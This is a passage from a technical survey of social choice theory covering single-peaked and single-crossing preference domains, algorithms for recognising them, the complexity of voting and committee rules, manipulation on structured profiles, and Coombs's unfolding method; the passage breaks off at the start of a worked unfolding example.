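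The theorem does not favor any rule on a domain with a cycle, because every rule violates at least one of the five axioms there. The Borda count violates independence on such a domain, and majority rule violates decisiveness. The theorem also compares rules by the domains on which they work well, without accounting for how often those domains occur, so it gives a group that expects frequent cycles no reason to prefer majority rule. Any group that adopts majority rule needs a fallback for cycles.

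### Ballots from outside the domain

Even if everyone's true preferences fit an axis, voters may submit rankings that do not. Kalai and Muller would count only ballots from the known domain, since any other ballot must be insincere. This works for a vote on a tax rate, where the ballot can ask only for each voter's favourite rate. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that in a presidential election, nobody is likely to know the domain in advance. Discarding unusual ballots would also exclude voters who sincerely hold unusual views.

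They instead accept all ballots and, if there is no Condorcet winner, draw the winner at random from the Smith set, the smallest set of alternatives that each beat every alternative outside it. Suppose a is the Condorcet winner when everyone is honest, and a group of voters changes the outcome by lying. Then some alternative b that could now win must at least tie with a on the reported ballots, although a majority truly prefers a to b. So at least one of the liars prefers a to b and risks ending up with b.

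Choosing a winner at random when there is a Condorcet cycle protects majority rule from manipulation only if the risk of a worse outcome deters voters from misreporting their preferences. Suppose three equal blocs of voters have the rankings abc, bca and cba, so that b wins. If the cba voters report cab, they create a cycle, and each alternative wins with probability one third. A cba voter who likes c very much and sees little difference between a and b would prefer this lottery to b.

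### Fairness to minorities

If 51 voters have the ranking abc and 49 have cba, preferences are single-peaked and the majority relation is transitive, but the majority winner, a, is the last choice of 49 voters. *Is Majority Rule the Best Voting Method?* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2003) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's related point that nearly everyone agrees a law should need majority support, but supporters of majority rule usually also believe that majority support should be enough.

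Arrow's conditions were not meant to guarantee fairness to minorities, so a defender of restricted domains can say that such fairness requires further conditions. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that their axioms do not suit every decision. For example, it might be proper to give more weight to people with low incomes when choosing a national health plan, or to favour the status quo when considering constitutional amendments. They report that without neutrality, the most robust rule keeps whichever alternative comes earlier in a fixed order unless everyone prefers the other. This gives each minority a veto, but it also lets one person block a change that everyone else wants.

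Individual rights raise a separate difficulty, which Sen illustrated with two people, Lewd and Prude, and a controversial book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewd most wants Prude to read it, then to read it himself, then for nobody to read it. Prude most wants nobody to read it, then to read it himself, then for Lewd to read it. If each may decide whether he himself reads it, then Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks them in that order and completes a cycle. These preferences are single-peaked on the axis "nobody, Prude, Lewd", so single-peakedness, which prevents cycles under majority rule, does not reconcile rights with the Pareto principle. A group can protect such rights by keeping private matters off the agenda.

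Majority rule also ignores how strongly people feel. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it excludes this information. He weakens it so that the collective preference between two alternatives may depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. Only the Borda count satisfies this weaker condition together with several standard axioms.

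In the example with 100 voters, 49 rank c between b and a, while the other 51 prefer a to b and rank them next to each other. On Maskin's view, this may be evidence that the minority cares more, which would justify choosing b. But if c withdraws, the ballots no longer contain that evidence and the Borda count chooses a, although nobody's feelings about a and b have changed.

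## Testing whether rankings fit a line, and how nearly

A restricted domain prevents cycles only if the voters' rankings fit it, and a group often has the ballots but doesn't know which axis they might fit. Trying every axis soon becomes impractical as the number of alternatives grows. Counting an axis and its reverse as one, there are 60 axes for five alternatives but more than 10^18 for 20. Using the voters' last choices makes the search much shorter.

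### Building an axis from the outside in

Suppose three voters have the rankings cbdae, bacde and decba. A voter's last choice is always at one end of the axis, so we can fill the axis from the ends towards the middle.

1. The last choices are e, e and a, so a and e are the two ends. Reversing an axis changes nothing, so we can put a on the left.
2. Without a and e, the rankings are cbd, bcd and dcb. The last choices are now d, d and b, so one of b and d goes next to a and the other next to e.
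3. The third voter likes both d and e more than b. If b were next to e, it would lie between them and her ranking would have a valley. So b goes next to a, and d goes next to e.
4. Only c remains, and the axis is a, b, c, d, e.

All three rankings are single-peaked on this axis. If a fourth voter with the ranking aebdc joins them, the last choices are e, e, a and c. Each voter's last choice must be at an end of the axis, and an axis has only two ends, so no axis fits all four voters.

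The search can also fail at a later step, as it does for abcd and dbca, the value-restricted pair that fits no axis. Here a and d go to the ends, but c then cannot go next to either of them.

Sometimes more than one axis fits the ballots. Without the third voter in the first example, e can be next to either d or a, so both abcde and dcbae fit. In 1994 Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed how to list all the axes once we have one. For each set of alternatives that all voters rank above everything else, we can either reverse that stretch of the axis or leave it alone. Here the remaining voters all rank a, b, c and d above e, so we may reverse those four.

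Elkind and colleagues credit the first fast test for single-peakedness to John Bartholdi and Michael Trick, who in 1986 turned the question into a problem about a table of zeros and ones. The table has a column for each alternative, and each row represents one voter's k best alternatives for some k, with a 1 for each alternative in that set. The profile is single-peaked exactly when we can reorder the columns so that the ones in every row are next to each other.

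This takes time proportional to m²n. Doignon and Falmagne reduced it to mn + m², and in 2008 Bruno Escoffier, Jérôme Lang and Meltem Öztürk reduced it to mn. The ballots contain mn entries, so no method that reads them all can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

In 1989 Trick used a similar method for trees. Any voter's last choice must be an end point of the tree, so the algorithm attaches it to a suitable neighbour, removes it and starts again. Fast tests also exist for circles. Every profile fits the graph that links all the alternatives to each other, so for graphs in general the question is how few links are enough. In *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (2020), Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová proved that finding the smallest number is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that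 have no known fast method.

### Small patterns that prove a misfit

Single-peakedness survives the removal of voters and alternatives, so a few ballots can prove that a whole profile is not single-peaked. In 2011 Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer showed that there is always such a proof, and that it takes one of two forms:

- Three voters each rank a different member of some triple last.
- For some alternatives a, b, c and d, one voter likes both a and d more than b, and b more than c, while another likes both c and d more than b, and b more than a.

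In the example with four voters, the first, third and fourth voters form the first pattern on a, c and e. The rankings dabc and dcba are an example of the second. Each of a and c is someone's last choice, so they must be the ends of the line. If b is next to a, it lies between a and d, and the first voter prefers both to b. If b is next to c, it lies between c and d, and the second voter prefers both to b.

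Similar lists exist for most of the other restrictions.

| Restriction | Patterns that must not occur |
|---|---|
| Value-restricted | a Condorcet cycle |
| Group-separable | three voters who each put a different member of a triple in the middle; two voters with the rankings abcd and bdac |
| Single-crossing | three voters who are each alone on some pair; four voters who split on two pairs in all four possible ways |
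| Euclidean on a line | no finite list is enough |

Jiehua Chen and co-authors proved the last entry in 2017. For arbitrarily large n, they constructed profiles of n voters in which the first voter's ranking requires the distance between one pair of alternatives to be smaller than the distance between a second pair, the second voter's ranking requires the second distance to be smaller than a third, and so on, until the last voter's ranking requires the last distance to be smaller than the first. These requirements cannot all hold at once. Without any one of the voters, the remaining rankings fit a line, so no smaller group of voters is enough to show the misfit.

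### Finding an order of the voters

A fast test for single-crossing preferences counts the pairs of alternatives on which two voters disagree. If three voters are in single-crossing order, the count for the first and third equals the count for the first and second plus the count for the second and third, because no preference switches back.

Suppose four voters submit the ballots acb, cba, abc and cab, in that order. We take the first two voters as reference points and work out the positions of the other two.

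| Ranking | Disagreements with acb | Disagreements with cba | Place in the order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acb | 0 | 2 | reference point | 0 |
| cba | 2 | 0 | reference point | 2 |
| abc | 1 | 3 | before acb, since 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 |
| cab | 1 | 1 | between the two, since 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |

Sorting by score gives the order abc, acb, cab, cba. If a voter's numbers fit none of the three possible places, the profile is not single-crossing. Otherwise, a last pass along the order checks that each voter's number of disagreements with the first voter equals the previous voter's number plus the number of disagreements between the two. The test takes time proportional to nm log m, and nobody knows whether it can be done in time proportional to mn, as the test for single-peakedness can.

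### Positions on a line and on a plane

To test whether preferences are Euclidean, we look for a position for every voter and every alternative. On a line, this is easy once we know the order of the alternatives, because each preference then gives a linear inequality. For example, if a < b, a voter at x who prefers the alternative at a to the one at b must be to the left of their midpoint, so x < (a + b)/2. Linear programming finds positions that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that there are none.

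The choice of axis matters, however. The rankings bcad and cbda are both single-peaked on a, b, c, d and on d, b, c, a. On the first axis, we can put the alternatives at −4, −1, 1 and 4 and each voter at her favourite, and distance then gives both rankings. No positions on the second axis do this. The first voter prefers b to c and the second prefers c to b, so the first must be to the left of the second. But the first also prefers a to d and the second prefers d to a, so the first must be to the right of the second.

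Doignon and Falmagne solved this problem too. They put the voters in single-crossing order and looked for an axis that could be added as a ranking at the start, with its reverse at the end, while keeping the profile single-crossing. Such an axis exists if the profile is both single-peaked and single-crossing, and if no suitable positions exist for that axis, none exist for any other. Doignon and Falmagne wrote for psychologists who study measurement, and economists and computer scientists did not know of their work until recently. Papers published in 2010 and 2014 gave new algorithms for the same problem without citing their work.

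There is no such method for a plane. If we knew where the alternatives were, each preference between two of them would restrict a voter to one side of a straight line. But when we have to place voters and alternatives at the same time, the inequalities contain products of unknown coordinates. Peters (2016) proved in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* that for every fixed number of dimensions above one, the test is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It is therefore NP-hard, and probably harder than the NP-complete problems, whose solutions can be checked quickly.

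Even writing down a solution can be infeasible, because some profiles that fit a plane need coordinates with exponentially many digits. The test is just as hard when each voter only divides the alternatives into a better and a worse class. If distance is measured along a grid of streets, the problem is probably easier, but *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists its NP-hardness as apparently open.

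### Ties and incomplete rankings

Many ballots contain ties, often because a voter ranks a few favourites and leaves the rest equal. We can still count a profile as single-peaked if the ties can be broken so that every ranking fits one axis. Equivalently, for every voter and every alternative, the alternatives that the voter likes at least as much must be consecutive on the axis. Bartholdi and Trick's table of zeros and ones therefore still gives a fast test. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) describes a faster one that takes time proportional to mn. It works only for profiles that contain, at least implicitly, a strict ranking of all the alternatives, which guides the search.

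Suppose three voters have the rankings ab(cd)e, (abc)de and (de)bca, with tied alternatives in brackets. The first voter's top two are a and b, so these must be adjacent on the axis. The third voter's top two are d and e, followed by b, so d and e must be together next to b, on the opposite side from a. This leaves c at one end. The second voter's top three are a, b and c, so c must be at the end next to a. But the third voter prefers every other alternative to a, which would then lie between c and b, so no axis fits.

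If voters may leave alternatives tied, their rankings can pass this test and still produce a majority cycle. Elkind and colleagues cite an example by Fishburn with five voters, whose rankings are bac, cba, cba, a(bc) and a(bc). All five fit the axis a, b, c if the last two voters' ties are broken in favour of b. But with the ties left in place, b beats a by three votes to two, a beats c by three to two, and c beats b by two to one. If those two voters ranked b above c, b would beat both rivals.

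If voters compare only some pairs of alternatives, deciding whether their ballots fit any axis is NP-complete, although checking them against a known axis remains easy. When ballots contain ties, it is also NP-complete to decide whether the ties can be broken so that some order of the voters makes the preferences single-crossing.

### Asking fewer questions

Knowing the axis reduces the number of questions needed to learn a voter's preferences. A question of the form "Do you prefer x or y?" is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining rankings, so finding an arbitrary ranking of ten alternatives takes at least 22 questions in the worst case. If the voter's preferences are single-peaked on a known axis, nine questions are enough, and m − 1 are enough for m alternatives.

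We again work from the ends of the axis inward. We ask the voter to compare the two end alternatives, put the one she likes less in the lowest open place in her ranking, and repeat with the remaining alternatives. On the axis a, b, c, d, e, a voter with the ranking cbdae prefers a to e, d to a, b to d and c to b, and these four answers determine her whole ranking. No method can guarantee fewer questions, because 16 rankings fit this axis and three comparisons can distinguish only eight.

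The answers cannot reveal that a voter does not fit the axis. A voter with the ranking aebdc prefers a to e, d, c and b, so the method records her ranking as abcde, which puts her second choice, e, last. Testing whether an axis fits therefore takes more questions than finding rankings on the assumption that it does.

### How far a profile is from fitting

A single voter can stop a profile from fitting a line. If thousands of voters have the ranking abcd and thousands more have dcba, the only axis that fits them all is a, b, c, d. If one more voter has the ranking abdc, which is one swap away from abcd, no axis fits everyone. Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2015), in *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?*, accept that real elections almost never fit exactly, so a measure of how nearly they fit is more useful than a yes or no. Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2012), in *Computational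 Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, compare nine such measures. The table applies five of them to four voters with the rankings cbdae, bacde, decba and aebdc.

| What we may change | Smallest number | One way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete voters | 1 | delete aebdc |
| Delete alternatives | 2 | delete c and e |
| Swap neighbours in ballots, counted in total | 4 | turn aebdc into abcde |
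| Swap neighbours in ballots, counted for the voter with the most swaps | 2 | use the axis e, d, b, a, c |
| Add further axes | 1 | give aebdc an axis of its own |

Deleting one alternative is not enough, because whichever one we delete, three different alternatives still come last among the other four. Deleting both c and e leaves the rankings bda, bad, dba and abd. In these, b never comes last, so the axis a, b, d fits.

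The two ways of counting swaps favour different axes. On a, b, c, d, e, three voters need no swaps and the fourth needs four, and no other axis has a lower total. On e, d, b, a, c, the second voter needs none and each of the others needs two, for example to turn cbdae into cabde. Which count is better depends on whether we think one person misunderstood the question or everyone was slightly careless.

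The other measures also correspond to different reasons why rankings might not fit a line. Deleting voters makes sense when a few people judge the options in their own way. Deleting alternatives makes sense when hardly anyone knows one of the candidates, or when voters reject a tax rate because it is the unpopular status quo. Using extra axes makes sense when some people judge candidates on economic policy and others on religion.

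The measures can disagree widely. If half of a large electorate has the ranking abcde and the other half ebcda, deleting the single alternative a makes the profile single-peaked, but doing so by deleting voters would mean removing half of them. The total number of swaps needed is always at least the number of voters to delete and at least the number of alternatives to delete, because each swap can be replaced by deleting the voter or one of the two swapped alternatives.

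### Which distances a computer can find

Finding the smallest number of alternatives to delete so that the rankings fit a line takes time proportional to m³n. Finding the smallest number of voters to delete is NP-complete, and so is finding the smallest number of swaps, under both ways of counting them. We can quickly check whether two axes are enough, but the same question for three or more is NP-complete.

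To show that finding the fewest voters to delete is hard, Bredereck and colleagues turn any network into a profile. Each node becomes a voter, and each link becomes three alternatives that all voters rank next to each other. Among these three, the voter at one end of the link ranks the second last, the voter at the other end ranks the first last, and everyone else ranks the third last. To remove this pattern, we must delete one of the two voters at the ends of the link, or everyone except those two. The smallest set of voters to delete therefore corresponds to the smallest set of nodes that touches every link, and finding that set is a classic NP-complete problem.

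One approximate method repeatedly finds voters who form one of Ballester and Haeringer's two forbidden patterns and deletes all of them, until neither pattern remains. Each pattern involves at most three voters, at least one of whom must be deleted, so the method never deletes more than three times as many voters as necessary. Elkind and Lackner's more refined algorithm never deletes more than twice as many as necessary.

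The difficulty is reversed for single-crossing preferences, where finding the fewest voters to delete is easy but finding the fewest alternatives to delete is NP-complete. In both domains, the easy problem is deleting from the set that the definition puts in order, which is the alternatives for single-peaked preferences and the voters for single-crossing ones. For value-restricted and group-separable preferences, both problems are NP-complete.

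These problems are much easier when the axis is known. Erdélyi and colleagues prove that every distance they study is then quick to compute. A council voting on tax rates can count the ballots that do not fit the natural order, but an analyst looking for the best axis for a list of films faces the hard version of the problem.

Another measure can be computed quickly without a known axis. Suppose residents rank library plans, with several designs for each site along a street. Their preferences over sites may be single-peaked while their tastes in design follow no pattern. If every voter ranks all the designs for a site next to each other, we can treat each site as one alternative and test the sites for an axis. Erdélyi and colleagues show that if no group formed in this way has more than two members, the profile still has a weak Condorcet winner. With three designs for one site, the designs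 can form a cycle.

### Chance fits and the risk of cycles

Random rankings rarely fit an axis unless there are few voters. With three alternatives, a profile fits as long as at least one alternative never comes last. If every ranking is equally likely, the probability of this is 78% for three voters and 5% for ten. With five alternatives, the chance that ten random rankings all fit one particular axis is (16/120)^10. There are 60 axes, so the chance that they fit any axis is at most 60 times this, or about one in nine million. If ten voters' rankings of five alternatives do fit an axis, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

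A profile that nearly fits can still contain a cycle. Erdélyi and colleagues give a family of examples that includes 500 voters with the ranking abc, 500 with cab and one with bca. Deleting the last voter, or swapping c and a on her ballot, makes the profile single-peaked. Without either change, a beats b by 1,000 votes to one, b beats c by 501 to 500, and c beats a by 501 to 500. But the example depends on an exact balance between the two blocs. If two of the cab voters ranked the candidates abc instead, a would beat both rivals.

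In 1969, Richard Niemi found that majority cycles become rarer as the share of voters who fit a common axis grows. A simple model with three alternatives shows how this happens. Suppose each voter fits the axis a, b, c with probability s, and is then equally likely to have any of the four single-peaked rankings. Otherwise, she is equally likely to have acb or cab.

With three voters, a cycle requires the rankings abc, bca and cab, or acb, cba and bac. Each set contains two rankings that fit the axis and one that does not, so the probability of a cycle is 3s²(1 − s)/8.

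| Share of voters expected to fit the axis | Probability of a cycle with three voters |
|---|---|
| 67% (all six rankings equally likely) | 5.6% |
| 80% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 0 |

As more voters fit the axis, the probability of a cycle falls much faster in a large electorate. With 1,001 voters and all six rankings equally likely, it is almost 9%. If three quarters of the voters fit the axis, b can expect about 56% of the vote against each rival. A cycle would require b to lose to one of them, which has a probability of less than one in 10,000.

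This calculation assumes that the voters who do not fit are split evenly between the two remaining rankings, and that those who do fit are spread evenly over the axis. If instead a quarter of the voters have the ranking cab and the rest are divided equally between abc and bca, three quarters of the electorate still fits the axis. But the majorities form a cycle, because a beats b with 62.5% of the vote, b beats c with 75%, and c beats a with 62.5%. The risk of a cycle therefore depends both on how many voters do not fit and on whether they agree with each other.

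## Voting problems that become easy on structured preferences

Even a profile that nearly fits an axis can contain a majority cycle, so a group needs a rule that gives a result for every profile. Three well-known rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise look for the smallest departure from the ballots:

- Kemeny's rule (1959) picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a voter orders a pair of alternatives the other way. The winner is the alternative at the top.
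- The rule of Charles Dodgson (1876), better known as Lewis Carroll, picks the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner.
- Young's rule (1977) picks the alternative that needs the fewest deleted voters to become a weak Condorcet winner.

Finding the winner is NP-hard under all three voting rules. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick, who studied the problem in 1989, warned that working out who had won could take longer than the winner's term in office.

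### Why cycles make these rules hard

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with voters. On each pair of alternatives, any ranking disagrees with at least the minority. If the majority relation is transitive and has no ties, it is itself a ranking and disagrees only with the minority on every pair, so Kemeny's rule chooses it. With ten alternatives, we can find it from 45 pairwise counts instead of comparing all 3.6 million rankings. If the majority relation has cycles, any ranking must overrule some majorities. Overruling one majority may break several cycles, so we cannot deal with each cycle separately.

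Dodgson's rule is hard for a similar reason. An alternative may need extra votes against several rivals, and moving it up one ballot can gain votes against some of them but not others. The problem is to choose the ballots on which the fewest swaps gain all the votes it needs. Under Young's rule, deleting a voter changes every pairwise vote. Deleting one who prefers b to a and a to c helps a against b but hurts it against c.

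A Condorcet winner needs no swaps or deletions, so it wins under both Dodgson's and Young's rules. An algorithm can therefore find the winner quickly on any domain that guarantees a Condorcet winner, without being given the axis, the tree or the order of the voters.

Finding the winner is easier than ranking the losing alternatives by how many swaps or deletions each needs to become the Condorcet winner. For single-crossing preferences, the number of deletions is easy to find. We delete voters from one end of the order until the median voter ranks the alternative first. For group-separable preferences, finding the winner is easy, but finding the number of deletions is NP-hard.

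### Even numbers of voters

Ties affect the three rules differently. In the profile bac, bac, cba, cba, b and c are both weak Condorcet winners, so both win under Young's rule with no ballots deleted. Both also win under Kemeny's rule, because the rankings bac, bca and cba each have four disagreements with the ballots, while the other three rankings each have eight. Only b wins under Dodgson's rule, which requires a strict Condorcet winner. Candidate b needs one swap, on a cba ballot, while c needs two, to pass both a and b on a bac ballot.

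*Bypassing Combinatorial Protections* (Brandt, Brill and colleagues, 2015) deals with both cases. Kemeny's and Young's rules elect exactly the weak Condorcet winners if there are any, so pairwise counts are still enough. The paper gives a separate algorithm for Dodgson's rule on single-peaked profiles, which works because every Dodgson winner is then a weak Condorcet winner and at least one smallest set of swaps changes at most two ballots. Elkind and colleagues report a later, similar algorithm for single-crossing preferences.

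### Choosing a committee along the axis

Committees are harder to choose than single winners, because the value of one member depends on who the others are. Under the rule that John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed in 1983, each voter is represented by their favorite committee member. With five candidates, the representative earns 4 points if the voter ranks that member first, 3 if second, and so on down to 0. The committee with the highest total wins. Finding it is NP-hard in general, but *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation* (Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann, 2014) gives a fast method for single-peaked preferences.

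Suppose five voters fill two seats from the candidates a, b, c, d and e, and their rankings are single-peaked on that axis.

| Ranking | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcde | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| bacde | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| cbdae | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| dceba | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| edcba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 6 |

The method builds committees from left to right, starting with one-member committees, whose scores are the totals. We then work out how much each score rises when we add a candidate further right. For example, b alone has 12 points. If d joins, the first three voters keep b, the fourth gains 3 points and the fifth gains 2, which makes 17. For each right-hand member, we keep only the highest-scoring committee.

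| Right-hand member | Best left-hand member | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | a | 8 + 5 | 13 |
| c | a or b | 8 + 8 or 12 + 4 | 16 |
| d | b | 12 + 5 | 17 |
| e | b | 12 + 4 | 16 |

The best committee is b and d. It does not include c, although c is the Condorcet winner and has the highest total.

With two seats, the method checks all ten pairs. It saves work from the third seat on, because we only need to compare a new candidate with the current right-hand member. Suppose e joins b and d. A voter represented by b prefers b to d. If she preferred e to b, d would lie between two candidates she likes better, which single-peakedness rules out. So only voters represented by d can switch to e. The best committee of three that ends in e therefore scores 18, the highest of 17 + 1 (adding e after d), 16 + 2 (after c) and 13 + 4 (after b). With 50 candidates and ten seats, there are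 more than ten billion committees, but the method makes only about 11,000 such comparisons.

Betzler and colleagues also considered a version that makes the worst-represented voter as well off as possible. For this version, we can ask how many seats are needed to give every voter one of her top two candidates. In the example, the top twos are ab, ab, bc, cd and de. We move along the axis and elect a candidate whenever some unrepresented voter has no top-two candidate further along. This elects b, which satisfies the first three voters, and then d, which satisfies the other two.

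In 1995 Burt Monroe proposed a rule under which every committee member must represent about the same number of voters. Betzler and colleagues showed that finding a winning committee under this rule remains NP-hard on single-peaked profiles for some ways of awarding points. Whether it is also NP-hard for the points used here was still open when Elkind and colleagues wrote their survey.

### Why linear programming finds whole committees

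Another way to elect a committee is to ask voters which candidates they approve of. Under proportional approval voting, a voter gives a committee 1 point for the first member she approves of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The committee with the most points wins, and finding it is NP-hard in general.

We can write the problem as a linear program, which maximises a total subject to linear limits. Each candidate receives a share of a seat between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to the number of seats. If a voter's approved candidates have shares adding up to 1.4, she contributes 1 point plus 0.4 of the next half point, or 1.2 in total. Computers solve linear programs quickly, but the solution may give candidates fractions of a seat. Suppose there are four candidates and two seats, and six voters each approve a different pair. Any two candidates score 5.5, because one voter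 approves of neither, but giving every candidate half a seat scores 6.

Peters (2016), in *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity*, proved that this gap disappears if the candidates can be ordered along an axis so that each voter approves an unbroken stretch of them. The program's coefficient matrix is then totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1, so the program always has an optimal solution in whole numbers.

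We can see why by laying the candidates' shares end to end along the axis and marking the line at one-unit intervals from a random starting point. Each candidate whose share contains a mark wins a seat. No share is longer than one unit, so no candidate wins two. A voter whose approved stretch is 1.4 units long gets two representatives 40% of the time and one otherwise, so on average she contributes 1.2 points, the same as in the program. Every voter's average contribution matches her contribution in the program in this way, so the average score of these committees equals the program's best score, and at least one of them reaches it.

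The computer does not have to find the axis. Standard integer-programming software first solves the version that allows fractions, and it finishes there if the approvals fit a line. Otherwise, it keeps searching and still finds the right answer. Peters shows that a similar program works for the Chamberlin–Courant rule. His result for approval voting disproved a conjecture that the problem remained NP-hard when approvals form intervals.

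### Trees, circles and profiles that nearly fit

Elkind and colleagues review which voting problems remain easy under other restrictions. In the table, a problem is "easy" if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the profile. The Kemeny column assumes an odd number of voters.

| Structure | Full Kemeny ranking | Chamberlin–Courant committee |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives on a line | easy | easy |
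| Voters on a line | easy | easy |
| Alternatives on a tree | NP-hard | NP-hard, but easy if the tree has few end points |
| Alternatives on a circle | NP-hard | easy |
| Voters on a tree | easy | easy |
| Group-separable | easy | NP-hard if only the top two places earn points |

Kemeny's rule is still hard to compute when preferences are single-peaked on a tree. We can take any profile and add a new alternative that everyone ranks first. The new profile is single-peaked on a star with that alternative at its center, but ranking the other alternatives is as hard as before.

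If preferences are single-crossing, each committee member represents a consecutive block of voters in the single-crossing order. If a represented two voters and b represented someone between them, the preference between a and b would switch twice, but it can switch only once. An algorithm can therefore process the voters in order instead of the candidates along the axis.

Group-separable preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner but still allow any two candidates to be a voter's top two. If each voter is a link in a network and the nodes at its ends are her top two candidates, a committee that includes at least one of every voter's top two is a set of nodes that touches every link. Finding a small set of this kind is the vertex cover problem, which is also why it is hard to find the fewest voters to delete. A structure that prevents majority cycles therefore does not necessarily make committees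 easy to choose.

A Chamberlin–Courant committee can still be found quickly if deleting a few candidates or voters makes the profile single-peaked. For candidate deletion, the running time grows steeply with the number of candidates deleted but only moderately with the size of the election. Voter deletion is harder to handle, because each additional deleted voter can raise the exponent of the election size in the running time. The problem becomes NP-hard again if voters' preferences can have up to three peaks.

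### When hardness was meant to protect elections

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that voters can sometimes gain by lying under any reasonable rule for three or more alternatives. Around 1990, Bartholdi and his co-authors suggested that a rule might still be safe if finding a successful lie is NP-hard. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed in *The Shield that Never Was* (2009) that this protection often disappears when preferences are single-peaked.

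In a veto election, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins. Votes may have different weights, as at a shareholders' meeting. For example, suppose candidate p has 7 votes against, q and r have none, and a coalition with weights 5, 4, 3 and 2 wants p to win or tie. The coalition must give q and r at least 7 votes against each, which it can do by splitting into 5 + 2 and 4 + 3. For coalitions of any size, deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete.

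If preferences must fit the axis q, p, r, nobody can veto p, so p always wins or ties for first. If they must fit the axis p, q, r, nobody can veto q, so p wins only if nobody vetoes p. The coalition doesn't have to solve a splitting problem in either case.

A single voter who does not fit the axis can make manipulation hard again. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011), in *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, call such voters mavericks. On the axis q, p, r, a maverick with weight 7 can veto p, and the coalition must again divide its vetoes between q and r. They prove that one maverick is enough to make manipulation NP-complete for three candidates under both the veto rule and the Borda count. Under the veto rule, manipulation stays easy with more mavericks if there are also more candidates. The k mavericks can veto at most k candidates,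 and the other voters veto only the two at the ends of the axis. If there are at least k + 3 candidates, someone has no vetoes, so the coalition can succeed only if p has none either.

Someone who runs an election can also try to control it by changing who takes part. Under approval voting, choosing which voters to add so that p wins is NP-hard in general. If each voter approves an interval of candidates along a common left-to-right order, we start with the nearest rival to the right of p who has at least as many approvals as p. Only voters who approve of p but not of this rival help, and among them we add those whose intervals extend least far to the left, because they help p's other rivals least. Repeating this for each rival on both sides shows whether p can win. The problem remains easy with a few mavericks, voters whose approvals don't form intervals, as long as their number grows no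 faster than the logarithm of the size of the election.

Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, choosing which candidates to add or remove to get a desired result is also NP-hard in general, but it is easy when preferences are single-peaked. A candidate's support then depends only on her nearest rival on each side of the axis. The problem becomes NP-hard again if each voter may rank any one candidate first, even if the rest of her ranking fits the axis.

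Some voting rules keep their computational protection against manipulation on single-peaked profiles. Manipulation by a weighted coalition remains NP-hard under the Borda count and under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places.

### How much this matters in practice

For Kemeny's, Dodgson's and Young's rules, it hardly matters whether a profile fits an axis exactly. A computer can count the pairwise votes first and search further only if there is no Condorcet winner or, for a full Kemeny ranking, if there is a cycle. That search may be short. If the number of voters is odd and the only cycle involves three alternatives, every other alternative either beats all three or loses to all three, so only the order of the three remains to be settled. For a harder case with 20 alternatives, a program can find the best order for each subset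 in turn, which means working through about a million subsets instead of 2.4 × 10^18 rankings.

Structure helps more in committee elections than in single-winner ones, because a Condorcet winner does not settle who should fill the other seats. The method of Betzler and colleagues needs an axis that fits every voter, but it can still give a good approximation when a few voters do not fit. Suppose 20 of 1,000 voters do not, and we choose the best committee for the other 980. With five candidates, each of the 20 can add at most 4 points, so this committee scores at most 80 points below the best possible one, out of a maximum of 4,000. If half of the voters do not fit, the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

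Peters suggests that giving the whole problem to modern software may be faster in practice than testing for structure and then running a special algorithm. He reports that such software solves single-peaked cases much faster than random ones, but he gives no timings. His theorem covers only profiles that fit the structure exactly, so the software's speed on profiles that nearly fit has to be measured.

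NP-hardness is also weaker protection against manipulation than it sounds, even on unrestricted profiles. It only means some cases are hard, as Faliszewski and his co-authors point out. In the weighted veto election, a standard method finds a split in time proportional to the size of the coalition multiplied by its total weight. For 100 shareholders with ten million shares between them, that is about a billion simple steps, which a computer can do in seconds. The coalition would have more trouble finding out how everyone else will vote, which all these models assume it knows.

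## Estimating hidden positions from votes and rankings

An axis orders the alternatives but doesn't show how far apart they are or where each voter stands. Psychologists and political scientists estimate these positions from rankings and votes, usually with data that no line fits exactly.

The American psychologist Clyde Coombs began this work in 1950. His model assumes Euclidean preferences on a line, where each person prefers whichever option is closer to her ideal point. Coombs worked back from the rankings to the positions, a method he named unfolding. *Advances in multidimensional unfolding* (Busing, 2010) quotes his picture of a hinge at a person's ideal point. Folding the line there merges the options on both sides into one sequence, ordered by distance from the hinge, which is the person's ranking. The researcher sees only the folded lines and has to unfold them to recover the positions.

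### Unfolding by hand

Suppose four options a, b, c and d are at 0, 2, 5 and 10 on a line. The preference between two options changes at their midpoint, and the six midpoints divide the line into seven stretches. Everyone within a stretch has the same ranking.

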